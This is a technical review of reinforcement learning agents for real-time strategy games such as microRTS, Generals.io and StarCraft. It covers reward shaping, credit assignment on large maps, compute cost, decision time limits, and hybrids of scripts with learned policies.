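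Without reward shaping, the agent soon learned to gather an army and attack most of the time, and experienced players who defended well could hold it off. Shaping led it to build up a material advantage and take fewer unnecessary risks. Straka and Schmid compared the agents by running 2,000 games between each pair. Each agent in the table also uses the methods of the agents above it.

| Agent | Against behaviour cloning | Against self-play | Against shaping |
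|---|---|---|---|
| With self-play | 68.8% | | |
| With shaping | 73.6% | 71.9% | |
| With population training | 73.6% | 78.4% | 70.2% |

Reward shaping raised the agent's win rate against the cloned agent by only about five percentage points, but the shaped agent won 71.9% of its games against the agent trained by plain self-play. It was evidently stronger because it dealt better with the aggressive style that plain self-play had produced.

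This result is consistent with the theorem that potential-based rewards don't change the best policies, because neither agent was close to an equilibrium. Plain self-play had reached a strategy that a good defender could exploit, while the added rewards gave the other agent a reason to value land and castles before it had learned how they lead to wins. The theorem doesn't cover which policies training finds first, and that made a large difference in Generals.io.

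Straka and Schmid do not say how they set the potential at the end of a game. If it kept its ordinary value, an agent could earn somewhat more reward by winning with a large lead than by winning early. The bounds on the potential would still prevent a loss from scoring higher than a win, as long as both players started even.

The complete agent then played Human.exe, a bot that a hobbyist had written without machine learning and that had often ranked among the top players on the public ladder. The agent won 54.82% of 529 games, with a 95% interval from 50.56% to 59.01%, so it is probably the stronger player, but only slightly. These games tested the whole system, including its training against a population of opponents, so the result does not measure the effect of shaping. Both the agent and Human.exe contained a good deal of human knowledge about the game.

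A few games still went badly in ways that recall the effects of event rewards in microRTS. In one, the agent kept capturing castles without responding to an attack on its own territory. Castles have the largest weight in the potential, but nobody has tested whether that weight caused the mistake. Straka and Schmid describe a more general problem in which the agent gets stuck in one mode, such as attacking, defending or taking castles.

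### RAISocketAI's changing reward

Goodfriend used rewards for in-game events to get RAISocketAI's training started, then reduced their weight until the agent was training almost entirely for wins.

An ordinary PPO agent has one value function, which predicts the total of all its rewards. RAISocketAI's network has three value heads, or separate outputs, each of which predicts a different reward:

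- **Shaped reward.** Similar to the values of Huang and colleagues, except that combat units which take longer to build earn more.
- **Win–loss reward.** Given only at the end of the game.
- **Cost-based reward.** Based on the difference in the cost of the two players' units, like the reward in CodeCraft.

Each head produces its own advantage estimate, and the program combines them:

$$\hat{A} = w_1 \hat{A}_{\text{shaped}} + w_2 \hat{A}_{\text{win–loss}} + w_3 \hat{A}_{\text{cost}}$$

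Suppose building another barracks has an advantage of 0.5 for the shaped reward, −0.2 for the win–loss reward and 0 for the cost-based reward. If these are weighted 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the combined advantage is 0.38, so training makes the order more likely. If the weights then change to 0, 1 and 0, the combined advantage becomes −0.2, and training makes it less likely. These numbers are invented, but RAISocketAI's weights also shifted from the shaped reward towards the win–loss reward, changing gradually between the phases of a schedule.

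When the reward weights change, each of the three value heads still predicts the same reward as before, whereas a single value function would be left predicting an outdated total. Each reward can also have its own discount, so a designer can set a longer horizon for wins than for harvested resources.

In the final phase, only the original goal is rewarded, so the best policies are again those that win. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a method, PIES, that preserves the best policies in the same way, by gradually reducing the weight of the extra reward to zero. But a policy may keep habits from the earlier phases if changing them would make it lose some games at first. Goodfriend also reduced the exploration bonus and the size of the updates towards the end of training, which makes the final play steadier but leaves less opportunity to unlearn such habits.

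Three maps needed special training, for which Goodfriend started from the finished policy and used a different schedule. The reward was win–loss only at first, then a mixture of win–loss and the shaped reward, then win–loss only again. On one of these maps, the policy started with a win rate below 10%, so wins were again too rare for it to learn much from them. After this training, the agents won more than 90% of their games on each map.

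According to Goodfriend, the winners of the first Lux AI season similarly trained their agent with shaped rewards on a smaller map before moving to win–loss rewards on the larger competition maps. The success of two contest-winning agents trained this way suggests that the approach is practical, but doesn't show how much it contributed, since both differed from other learned agents in many respects. Goodfriend found that RAISocketAI's cost-based reward did not help to train the base model and mostly left it out for the largest maps. He later dropped the shaped reward altogether by starting from behaviour cloning, which gave the policy enough skill to win some games from the outset.

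### Capture the flag against two scripts

Kliem and Dasgupta's *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* (2023) is the most detailed study of shaping in this group, and it shows how much the effect of shaping depends on the opponent. They used a simulated capture-the-flag game between two marine robots, which they call an RTS game although it has no economy and each side controls a single vehicle. They trained only the defender, which must tag the attacker before it can carry off the flag.

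Both attackers were scripted. The easy one followed a fixed path and ignored the defender, while the hard one tried to avoid getting tagged. Without shaping, the defender received rewards only for scoring events, such as a tag, the capture of the flag, or leaving the field. Shaping added a penalty that grew near the boundaries, a reward for getting close to the attacker, or both.

Shaping generally shortened training. The defender's final scores stayed about the same or fell slightly against the easy attacker, and fell by about 20% against the hard one. Doubling the rate at which the extra rewards changed with distance restored the scores against the hard attacker and kept the faster training, but it lowered scores and lengthened training against the easy one. Kliem and Dasgupta conclude that a designer has to retune the reward for each opponent.

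The two kinds of shaping also suited different opponents. The boundary penalty kept the defender near the middle of the field, where the easy attacker passed, but left room for the hard attacker to go around. The reward for closeness worked better against the hard attacker. A defender given both often chased the attacker out of bounds and lost points, until the researchers made the boundary penalty about twice as strong as the reward for closeness.

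Shaping did help when the defender trained against both attackers. When the opponent changed at random between training games, the defender with shaping learned to play well against each, while the one without had not settled on a good policy after 800,000 steps. When the defender trained against one attacker and then the other, shaping prevented it from forgetting how to play against the first. But a defender that had trained against only one attacker did much worse against the other, and shaping barely improved this.

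The paper cites the potential-based formula, but the rewards it lists depend directly on the current distance to the boundary or the opponent and do not subtract the potential of the previous state. If the program used them as printed, the defender could earn points by staying close to the attacker without ever tagging it, and the formula's guarantee that the best policies stay unchanged would not apply. This would make the lower scores against the hard attacker unsurprising.

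### Writing the plan directly

A script's author can specify how many barracks to build, as LightRush's rules do with one, without deciding how many points a barracks is worth. With a reward, the designer assigns points to buildings and soldiers, and training determines how many of each the agent produces. The GridNet agents' extra barracks were a reasonable response to a reward that gave points for building them, even though its designers wanted the agents to win.

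When a learned policy builds too many barracks, the cause may be the reward for buildings, the reward for the soldiers they produce, the discount factor or the choice of opponents, whereas in a script the cause is one of its rules.

But a programmer can also write a bad plan into a script. Replicator, one of the scripts for CodeCraft, first builds harvesters and drones that can construct others, then attacks with swarms of small drones. Winter, who wrote it, thought this was a solid strategy. The learned agents won between 90% and 98% of their games against it. They attacked early with fast, well-armed drones, and Replicator's investment in its economy left it exposed. Replicator was also at a disadvantage because Winter had tuned it to give orders at every tick of the game clock, while the test games allowed orders only at every tenth tick.

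Destroyer, Winter's other script, did better. It sends out cheap, fast drones to find the enemy's main ship and then attacks with heavier ones. The learned agents won about 70% of their games against it. They sometimes sent their whole army after one of the scouts and lost the main ship to the real attack. Pursuing an enemy to its last known position had worked well in self-play, where the rest of the enemy's forces were usually nearby. The reward correctly penalized losing the ship heavily, but the agents had met too few opponents that used scouts in this way to learn to keep some drones at home.

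## Large maps, long games, training cost and decision time

RAISocketAI's results depend heavily on the map. Goodfriend tested the finished agent on the eight maps announced for the 2023 competition. Its opponents were two past winners and the two rush scripts, in versions that can also handle fog of war. The agent usually played 100 games against each opponent on each map, half from each side, and a draw counted as half a win. The table gives its win rates in per cent.

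| Map | Average | Mayari | CoacAI | LightRush | WorkerRush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basesWorkers8x8A | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 95 |
| FourBasesWorkers8x8 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NoWhereToRun9x8 | 98 | 99 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| basesWorkers16x16A | 97 | 98 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| TwoBasesBarracks16x16 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 89 | 100 |
| DoubleGame24x24 | 98 | 100 | 94 | 98 | 100 |
| BWDistantResources32x32 | 94 | 99 | 88 | 90 | 99 |
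| (4)BloodBath.scmB | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 |

Across the first seven maps combined, the agent won more than 96% of its games. On (4)BloodBath.scmB, the largest of the eight maps at 64×64, it beat WorkerRush but lost every game to the other three scripts.

Goodfriend offers two explanations. The first is that games on the largest map are much longer. A later version of his agent averaged about 3,500 steps there, compared with about 925 on the next largest map. The second is that players on the largest map seem to do better if they build up their forces before attacking, whereas an immediate rush works well on the other maps.

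The second explanation may be incomplete, because LightRush does not build up its forces either, yet it won every game. LightRush spends its first resources on a barracks, and on a large map the long walk between bases gives it time to do so safely. The learned agent may have needed stronger units more than it needed to build up its forces before attacking.

### Credit for early decisions

Credit assignment, or working out which decisions led to a result, becomes harder as games get longer, partly because of the discount factor. The table shows how much of a final reward remains at the opening position under three discount factors. Huang and colleagues used the first, RAISocketAI's main training used the second for its win–loss reward, and Goodfriend chose the third for later training on the largest maps.

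| Steps until the win | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ | $\gamma = 0.99983$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 925 | 0.009% | 40% | 85% |
| 3,500 | practically 0 | 3% | 55% |

A discount factor close to 1 keeps a distant win valuable, but it also ties every order to the luck and mistakes of thousands of later steps. PPO usually limits this noise with a method called generalised advantage estimation:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

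Here $V$ is the value function, $\delta_t$ measures how much better or worse one step turned out than $V$ predicted, and $\lambda$ controls how far back that prediction error counts. RAISocketAI uses $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.99$ for the win–loss reward, so an error gets about 37% of its full weight in judging an order given 90 steps earlier and about 0.005% in judging one given 900 steps earlier.

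In a long game, the result therefore provides almost no direct training signal for the opening moves. Training for those moves depends on the value function, which learns from the end of the game backwards, so an error in its estimates of late positions can distort its estimates of all earlier ones.

The way PPO collects its data adds to this dependence. For the network that plays the largest maps, Goodfriend's program took 256 steps from each running game, updated the network and continued the games. A game of 3,500 steps is split into about 14 pieces, and only the last contains the result. In the other 13, the program uses the value function's prediction in place of everything that happens later.

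Longer games also give a network fewer results to learn from. This network trained for 200 million steps, enough for about 216,000 games of 925 steps but only about 57,000 games of 3,500 steps.

### Finding the enemy by accident

An untrained policy moves its units more or less at random, so they cover distance slowly. After $n$ moves, a unit is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ cells from where it started, ignoring walls and other units. It needs around 64 moves to get eight cells away and around 3,600 to get 60. On a large map, such a policy will seldom attack an enemy base, so it gets little experience of what wins.

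Large maps can make learning harder even without an opponent. *Comparing Observation and Action Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning in μRTS* (2019) reports experiments in which agents only had to harvest resources. Agents that observed the area around one unit generally did better than agents that observed the whole map and had to locate their units first. This advantage did not necessarily hold on larger maps, where exploration and sparse rewards became a serious problem.

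A build-up strategy may be especially hard to find by trial and error. A policy that holds its soldiers back but still attacks too early could do worse than one that attacks at once, so small changes in the right direction would bring no reward.

### Rules and networks on a larger map

The rule for attacking the nearest enemy only compares distances, so a script can use it unchanged on 8×8 and 64×64 maps. WorkerRush wins far less often as the map grows, but its units still reach the enemy.

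RAISocketAI uses a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every cell and so can also accept maps of different sizes. But a filter three cells wide passes information only one cell in each direction per layer. Information about an enemy 60 cells away would need 60 such layers to reach the soldier who should attack it. Designers reduce the number of layers needed by shrinking the map inside the network. RAISocketAI's main network has a stage in which each cell represents a 4×4 block of the map. In its network for the largest maps, each cell represents a block of up to 32×32, which reduces a 64×64 map to four cells.

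Even if the information arrives, the network may not produce a useful order. On a 16×16 map, no enemy is more than 15 columns away, so training there never includes a unit whose target is 50 columns away.

However, learned behaviour can carry over to larger maps. In *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional policy for the first season of Lux AI on 12×12 maps, then moved it to 32×32 maps. Without further training, its workers gathered fuel and built cities in a fairly organised way. After fine-tuning, the policy won 90% of its games on the larger maps against the agent that had won the Kaggle contest. A policy trained for 1.6 million games on 32×32 maps alone won 20%.

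The comparison favours the first policy because it had already played millions of games on small maps. The paper also gives the length of the fine-tuning as about 1 million games in one place and 1.8 million in another. But training is much faster on small maps. On the large ones, the simulator ran 2.5 times slower and each network update took five times as long.

A Lux game lasts 360 turns whatever the size of the map, so Chen and colleagues' policy had to handle larger maps but not longer games. Goodfriend tried the same approach in microRTS after the competition, starting from a policy trained on maps of up to 16×16. After more than 100 million further steps, it reached only 60% on the distant-resources map and less than 20% on (4)BloodBath.scmB. The two games differ in many ways, but the results are consistent with long games causing much of the difficulty.

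### Training on one map alone

RAISocketAI's main policy had trained only on maps of up to 16×16 cells. Goodfriend raised the agent's win rate on BWDistantResources32x32 from under 10% to over 90% with 100 million steps of training on that map alone. The network's design stayed the same, so the design had not kept the agent from winning on a 32×32 map.

This remedy works only if the developer knows the map in advance. The microRTS AI competition also uses hidden maps, on which RAISocketAI has to rely on a general network for maps of that size. Under its 2025 rules, an agent gets one hour to prepare the first time it plays a new map, but training on the distant-resources map took 3.6 days on a GPU.

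Recent contests provide little evidence about large maps. All ten public maps for 2025 are 16×16, and the MicroRTS LLM Competition uses only one 8×8 map and one 16×16 map.

### GPU-days and programming effort

The table breaks down RAISocketAI's 70 GPU-days of training.

| Networks for | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| Maps up to 16×16 | 23.6 |
| NoWhereToRun9x8 | 3.6 |
| DoubleGame24x24 | 5.3 |
| BWDistantResources32x32 (two networks) | 8.6 |
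| Other maps up to 32×32 | 10.2 |
| Larger maps | 19.0 |
| Total, before rounding | 70.4 |

Training the network for the largest maps took more than a quarter of this time, and on those maps the agent lost to every benchmark script except WorkerRush. Goodfriend trained this network and the general 32×32 network for the same number of steps on the same model of GPU, but the one for the largest maps took almost twice as long.

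He had also cut its training short at 200 million steps for lack of time, while the policy for small maps had 300 million plus three rounds of fine-tuning. More training might have helped, but a later agent that had a larger network and was first trained by behaviour cloning still hardly ever beat CoacAI or Mayari on the largest map.

The computing needed for training varied widely in other projects. Huang and colleagues trained their single-map agent in about 60 hours on one GPU. AlphaStar trained on 3,072 specialised processor cores and up to 50,400 ordinary ones for 44 days.

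Comparable figures for writing a script are hard to find. IEEE CoG's 2025 *MicroRTS Competition* announcement lists college students and people learning to program as its target audience, and one of the organisers had already run small microRTS tournaments in a university course. Students can evidently write working scripts, but this doesn't show how long it took to write a winner such as Mayari or TMA.

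GPU-days don't measure a developer's working time either, since Goodfriend also had to write and debug the training software. The difference in preparation is clearer when the map changes. LightRush runs on a new map without any, while RAISocketAI needed days of extra training for each of three maps.

### Two-Bridge

*Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) presents a StarCraft II benchmark for researchers with modest computing budgets. It leaves out the economy and the fog of war, but units still have to walk long distances. A cliff divides the map, and units can cross it only by two bridges. The agent controls five marines, basic soldiers that shoot from a distance. They win by reaching an unguarded beacon or by killing all the enemy marines, who stand still until provoked. They lose if they all die or if five minutes (600 decisions) pass.

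The benchmark has nine versions. The agent faces three, five or eight enemies, and the enemies, the beacon or both are across the cliff from it. Panda and colleagues trained three standard algorithms from scratch on each version for 10 million steps, with three random starts. They used a single workstation with one GPU.

When both goals were across the cliff, win rates generally stayed below 60% and did not rise steadily. Most of the final agents' games ran out of time. Putting the enemies on the agents' side of the cliff made little difference, and the agents usually lost the fights that took place. Five marines rarely beat even three enemies. The agents made the clearest progress when the beacon was on their side of the cliff, though they still often ran out of time.

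The distance to the beacon probably explains part of this. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the 25 points for reaching it are worth about 15 points from 50 decisions away and 0.16 from 500 away. But the agents also received points for every step towards the beacon, and they lost nearby fights, so distance cannot be the only difficulty.

The shaped reward may have contributed. It gives the same reward for approaching the beacon as for approaching the enemies, so a step towards one and directly away from the other has a net reward of zero. Panda and colleagues describe the agents as indecisive but did not test whether the reward caused this. The training was also short, with one-thirtieth of the steps Huang and colleagues used for one microRTS map.

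Eighteen earlier trial runs produced many combat wins against three enemies, but the researchers later judged those results unreliable. The list of attack orders available to the agent revealed information about where the enemies were, so it did not have to search for them. Each run took five or six days on one GPU, for a total of at least 90 GPU-days, more than all of RAISocketAI's training.

A script that knew the beacon's position could order the marines to walk there. The learned agents had to work from a coarse map without exact positions, so the benchmark tests how well agents learn and does not compare them with scripts.

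### A hundred milliseconds per step

In 2023, an agent forfeited the game if it exceeded the limit of 100 milliseconds per step by more than 20 milliseconds. When RAISocketAI skips a turn because its network is too slow, the game continues. One skipped turn does little harm because units continue with their existing orders. If the agent keeps skipping turns, units without orders stand still while the enemy attacks.

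The computation a convolutional network needs grows with the area of the map. RAISocketAI's main network needs 0.70 billion basic operations (a multiplication and an addition each) for one decision on a 16×16 map and 2.81 billion on a 32×32 map. At that rate, it would need about 11 billion on a 64×64 map. Goodfriend therefore used a smaller network, which needs only 1.41 billion, for the largest maps. As a result, the network used on the hardest map for learning has fewer than a third as many adjustable parameters as the main one.

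For the distant-resources map, RAISocketAI has two networks. It uses the larger one if the computer can run it in under 75 milliseconds, and the smaller one otherwise. In the benchmark, the larger network won 88% of its games against CoacAI and 99% against Mayari. The smaller one won 23% and 58%, in only 20 games against each. A slow computer can therefore weaken the agent even if the agent never misses a turn. The two networks were also trained differently, so size may not explain the whole gap.

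### Late decisions and wrong decisions

On Goodfriend's computer, RAISocketAI lost only five benchmark games because of the time limit. Results on the tournament's computers were quite different. The table shows the agent's win rates in per cent against Mayari in both settings and against ObiBotKenobi, the runner-up, in the tournament.

| Map | Mayari, benchmark | Mayari, tournament | ObiBotKenobi, tournament |
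|---|---|---|---|
| basesWorkers8x8A | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| FourBasesWorkers8x8 | 98 | 100 | 20 |
| NoWhereToRun9x8 | 99 | 70 | 83 |
| basesWorkers16x16A | 98 | 100 | 95 |
| TwoBasesBarracks16x16 | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| DoubleGame24x24 | 100 | 75 | 78 |
| BWDistantResources32x32 | 99 | 35 | 35 |
| (4)BloodBath.scmB | 0 | 0 | 28 |

The organisers split the games on each map into five or ten jobs, each a complete round-robin among all the agents. On basesWorkers8x8A, RAISocketAI's win rates in the five jobs were 98%, 100%, 100%, 5% and 28%, although it played the same opponents with the same network each time. With 64 games in each job, chance cannot explain such differences.

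The agent played four games against each opponent in each of these jobs. If it won all four in three jobs and lost all four in the other two, it would win 12 of 20 games, or 60%. Its win rate on this map was 60% against each of Mayari, ObiBotKenobi, 2L and the fog-of-war version of WorkerRush. An agent with poor tactics would normally do better against the weaker opponents.

Over the whole tournament, Mayari and ObiBotKenobi won all their games against RandomBiasedAI, which plays almost at random. RAISocketAI won only about 86% of its games against RandomBiasedAI, although it beat Mayari in most of their games. It may have lost to such a weak opponent because its units often stood idle.

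Goodfriend infers that some jobs ran on slow servers. He had worked with the organisers to reduce the risk of late decisions, but he had difficulty reproducing the competition's results on his own machines. A fault in the connection between the game and the agent's program could have produced the same pattern. Recorded decision times for each job would show which explanation is right.

Slow servers do not explain all the defeats. On FourBasesWorkers8x8, RAISocketAI won every game against Mayari but only 20% of its games against ObiBotKenobi. Late decisions should have harmed it against both, so its policy was probably poorly suited to ObiBotKenobi. On the largest map, it lost to Mayari even on a fast enough computer. On the distant-resources map, the weaker network and late decisions may both have contributed to its defeats.

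More or different training may correct an agent's wrong decisions, but fixing late ones requires faster computing or a different time rule. Goodfriend suggests using software that might run the main network two to three times faster, and allowing a reserve of extra time for the whole game. One of his later agents averaged 55 milliseconds per turn on the largest map and exceeded 100 milliseconds in only 0.016% of turns, yet it forfeited 11% of its games there. He estimates that even one second of reserve per game would have prevented most of these losses.

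In Lux AI's first season, agents had three seconds per turn and a reserve of 60 more seconds to draw on during the game. Language models need even more flexible timing because their response times vary. In *OpenRA-RL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that existing RTS platforms do not allow for this, and they offer one that does.

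## Combining hand-written rules with learning

An agent can follow hand-written rules for some decisions and a learned policy for others. The table shows how six approaches divide the work.

| Approach | Written by hand | Learned or searched for |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning a script | the script that the network copies | all orders, first by copying and then from reward |
| Portfolio search | a few small scripts | which script each unit follows, found by simulation |
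| Learned choice among scripts | the scripts | which script to use, and when |
| Program synthesis | a small programming language | the program |
| Learned control under commands | the commands and the tests of obedience | the unit orders and the choice of commands |
| Language-model planning | the instructions and the code that carries out orders | the model's general knowledge, acquired beforehand |

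### Scripts as teachers

After the 2023 competition, Goodfriend tried starting from behaviour cloning. microRTS has no human replays, so he ran games in which Mayari played itself, CoacAI and LightRush, and trained networks to predict Mayari's orders. The loss for one step of a game was

$$L = -\frac{1}{n_t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $a_t$ stands for Mayari's orders and $n_t$ is the number of units that received one. The loss is small when the network gives Mayari's orders a high probability. Without the division by $n_t$, a step with 20 orders would count roughly 20 times as much as a step with one. The same games also taught the value function to predict who would win, so PPO could take over with a reward for winning and losing only.

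The table gives average win rates in per cent over the eight competition maps, with 20 games per opponent on each map. The two rush scripts are again the versions that can handle fog of war.

| | WorkerRush | LightRush | CoacAI | Mayari | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After cloning | 65 | 96 | 78 | 44 | 71 |
| After PPO fine-tuning | 99 | 84 | 83 | 84 | 88 |

The clone's 44% win rate against Mayari is close to the 50% a perfect copy would get. But against WorkerRush, which Mayari usually beats, the clone lost all 20 games on the 24×24 map and won only 10% on one of the 16×16 maps. The games used for cloning included none against WorkerRush, so the network had no examples of how Mayari responds to it. Copying a script's orders from some games doesn't reproduce its rules, which would also apply in other games.

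Fine-tuning raised the win rates against WorkerRush on these two maps to 98% and 100%. The drop from 100% to 0% against LightRush, mentioned earlier, came on another 16×16 map, TwoBasesBarracks16x16. On maps of this size, the agent trained only against CoacAI, Mayari and versions of itself. Training may not have corrected the weakness because the agent was never penalized for losing to LightRush. That can't be the whole explanation, because WorkerRush was also missing from training and the agent became much better against it.

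On the largest map, where the training opponents included both rush scripts, the agent's win rate against LightRush rose from 63% to 88%. But its win rate against two stronger scripts, also training opponents, fell from 20% to 0% against CoacAI and from 40% to 5% against Mayari. Chance could explain the loss of about four wins against CoacAI, but is less likely to explain the drop from about eight wins to one against Mayari. Of the 48 parallel games, 40 were self-play and only two each were against CoacAI and Mayari. During fine-tuning, the policy's win rate in training fell from 40–50% to 20%, then recovered to 40%. Goodfriend suggests adding a penalty for diverging too far from the cloned policy, as a Lux AI developer had done when moving to larger maps.

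Cloning and fine-tuning took 72 GPU-days in all, about the same as RAISocketAI, but the largest map accounted for most of that. For maps of up to 16×16 cells, the two stages took about 7.5 days, compared with 23.6 for RAISocketAI's main network. The new agent won 99% of its games on the distant-resources map without a network trained for that map alone.

### Scripts as a set of actions

A designer can also keep the scripts in the finished agent and let another method choose among them. Portfolio greedy search, the method behind the StarCraft battles described earlier, does this by simulation. Churchill and colleagues gave it three scripts. All three attack the weakest enemy first and avoid wasting shots on enemies that are already certain to die. They differ in how a unit moves: one script advances, one backs away while the unit reloads, and one never moves. The search has three steps:

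1. Give every unit the same script.
2. For one unit, try each script in turn, simulate the fight for up to 100 turns, and keep the script with the best result.
3. Do the same for each of the other units, then issue the orders when the time limit of 10 milliseconds is up.

With 15 units, this requires 45 simulations, whereas testing every combination of scripts would require $3^{15}$, or more than 14 million.

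Churchill and colleagues also tested a learned policy in the same battles, against the same opponent, which attacks the closest enemy. The scores below come from StarCraft itself, where a draw counts as half a win.

| Battle | Attack-closest script | Portfolio search | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ranged and 3 melee units on each side | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 5 marines against 5 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
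| 15 marines against 16 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| 15 flying units against 17 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

In the flying battle, the script that backs away while reloading scored 0.88 on its own, so the search added little to one good script. In the battle of 15 marines against 16, the same script scored 1.0 in the simulator and 0.01 in StarCraft. An attack-closest script, run through the same software, scored 0 in the simulator and 0.55 in StarCraft. Adding the attack-closest script to the portfolio would probably not have helped, because its poor results in the simulator would have led the search to avoid it.

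A learned selector such as CherryPi's, which chose among hand-written build orders, avoids this problem because it trains in the real game. Gehring and colleagues could train their network to predict the opponent's hidden units because the full game state is visible to developers during training. This encourages the network to use small clues from scouting.

TStarBots, a StarCraft II project from 2018, included a learned agent and a rule-based one. The learned agent chose among high-level actions that hand-written code carried out. Both agents beat the game's built-in opponents in full games, including at difficulty levels where those opponents cheat, so the result doesn't show that learning to choose actions worked better than choosing them with hand-written rules.

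The most recent example, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-Based Scripts* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), deals with small battles. It uses eleven hand-written scripts for groups of marines. Some attack, for instance by concentrating fire on the weakest enemy, while others retreat, gather the group or lure the enemy. Two are deliberately useless, one doing nothing and the other acting at random.

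The agent makes its decisions in two stages. It first chooses a clustering strength $C_s$ between 0 and 1, which divides its $N$ units into

$$C_k = \lceil N(1 - C_s) + C_s \rceil$$

groups of nearby units. Eight marines form one group at a strength of 1, five at 0.5, and eight at 0. The agent then chooses a script for each group. To recognise similar positions, the program calculates an influence map, on which each of the agent's own units adds positive values to the cells around it and each enemy adds negative ones. It turns the map into an image and reduces the image's colours to a short code.

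Instead of a neural network, the agent uses tables that store the expected return $Q(s, \omega)$ of choosing script $\omega$ in situation $s$. After each decision, it updates the entry:

$$Q(s, \omega) \leftarrow Q(s, \omega) + 0.1\left[r + 0.9 \max_{\omega'} Q(s', \omega') - Q(s, \omega)\right]$$

Suppose an entry is 5, the script brings a reward of 4, and the best entry for the next situation is 10. The new estimate of the return is 4 + 9 = 13, so the entry moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 13 and becomes 5.8.

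In six battles with equal numbers of marines, four or eight on each side, the agent, which used scripts, won between 92.5% and 100% of its test games against StarCraft II's built-in AI. MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams of agents that uses neural networks and no scripts, won all its test games. In the battle where the scripted agent won 92.5%, six methods with neural networks each won at least 98.9%. The built-in AI was too weak an opponent to show much difference between the methods, but the scripts did not make the agent stronger than the other methods.

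The scripts made the agent easier to understand. The two useless scripts ended up with the lowest values, as they should, and in one four-marine battle the table favoured two groups that concentrate on the most threatening enemy. A developer can read these preferences directly and trace a bad choice to one entry. But the agent can't discover a manoeuvre that none of the eleven scripts contains.

### Programs found by search

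2L and LISS use program synthesis, in which the programmer supplies only a language whose instructions make sense in the game, such as harvesting, training a unit or attacking the closest enemy. The following invented program is written in such a language.

```
for each unit, use the first line it can obey
  train a worker, if there are fewer than 3
  harvest, if fewer than 2 workers are harvesting
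  build a barracks, if there is none
  train a light unit
  attack the closest enemy
```

The base trains workers, two of them harvest, and the third builds a barracks and then joins the attack. The barracks trains light units, which can execute only the last line. If the search deletes the line about the barracks and changes 3 to 20, these two small edits turn the program into a worker rush, a very different strategy that still works. A policy gradient changes a network's behaviour gradually, and the policies it passes through between two such strategies might lose every game.

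The language and the test opponents limit how useful the search is. The search cannot produce a rule that the language can't express, and most random edits make a program worse. InnateCoder uses programs written by a language model to give the search a better starting point, because pieces of them already resemble sensible play.

The finished program chooses actions quickly, and a programmer can read and edit it like any other script. Such programs have done well against both scripts and networks, with 2L nearly even against Mayari and LISS winning against RAISocketAI.

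### Learned control under written commands

CherryPi had a learned strategist and mostly hand-written unit control. The command-following agent of Leenders and colleagues learns both strategy and unit control, but people wrote the commands that connect them. Its strategist issues four commands at a time, and a neural network called the executor gives the units their orders.

| Slot | Commands | Example of a test of success |
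|---|---|---|
| Economy | STABILIZE, GROW, HOLD, DOUBLE_BARRACKS | GROW: at least one more worker within 300 steps |
| Army | LIGHT, HEAVY, RANGED and the three pairs of these | LIGHT: at least three new military units, at least 75% of them light |
| Posture | OFFENSE, DEFENSE, SPLIT, FLANK | OFFENSE: an attacking formation for at least half of the steps that count |
| Workers | ECON_ONLY, HARASS | HARASS: a worker in the enemy's half for 40 checks in a row |

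These give 4 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 192 combinations. The commands set goals, and the executor decides how to achieve them. For example, it decides where to build a barracks and how its soldiers fight.

An agent could earn a fixed bonus for obeying, but a large bonus might lead it to obey at the cost of losing. Leenders and colleagues instead set a success rate as a constraint. If $\rho_c$ is the share of attempts in which the executor carries out command $c$, the aim is

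$$\max_\theta\, J(\theta) \quad \text{while} \quad \min_c\, \rho_c(\theta) \ge 0.8$$

where $J$ is the ordinary return from the game and the minimum runs over all sixteen commands. Each command has its own weight $\lambda_c$, which the training program adjusts after an update:

$$\lambda_c \leftarrow \lambda_c + 0.01\,(0.8 - \bar\rho_c)$$

Here $\bar\rho_c$ is a smoothed average of the recent success rate, and the weight stays between 0.05 and 1. If the executor carries out a command only 60% of the time, the weight rises by 0.002 per update, so it would take 100 updates to go from 0.3 to 0.5. Once the success rate passes 80%, the weight falls again. The weights enter PPO through the combined advantage

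$$\hat{A} = \hat{A}_{\text{game}} + \sum_{j=1}^{4} \lambda_{c_j} \hat{A}_j$$

where $c_j$ is the command in slot $j$ and $\hat{A}_j$ measures progress in obeying it. The program first rescales each advantage so that differences in the size of the rewards do not decide the outcome. RAISocketAI also combined several advantages, but its weights followed a schedule chosen in advance, whereas these respond to what the agent has learned.

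The strategist keeps a record of how often each combination of commands has won against each training opponent. It looks at what the current opponent has built and trained, estimates which training opponents it resembles, and picks commands with a good record against them. During training it also tries combinations whose value is uncertain. For the first 40% of training, the commands came from generated schedules covering a wide range of combinations. These schedules were still used in 40% of games after that, so the executor had to practise strategies that the strategist would not have chosen.

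### Where the gain came from

The researchers used the 100-game matches described earlier to compare the system with their conventional PPO agent, which had the same basic network, opponents and number of training steps. The table again leaves out draws. It also includes a third version, in which the executor kept one combination of commands for the whole game. The researchers chose that combination for each opponent in separate trial games.

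| Opponent | Conventional agent | With the strategist | With fixed commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI (held out) | 1% | 34% | 47% |
| ObiBotKenobi (held out) | 55% | 97% | 100% |
| Huang and colleagues' GridNet agent | 61% | 93% | 90% |
| TMA | 100% | 95% | 95% |

The commanded agent also won 97 of 100 games against the conventional one. Its results against the other opponents were about the same.

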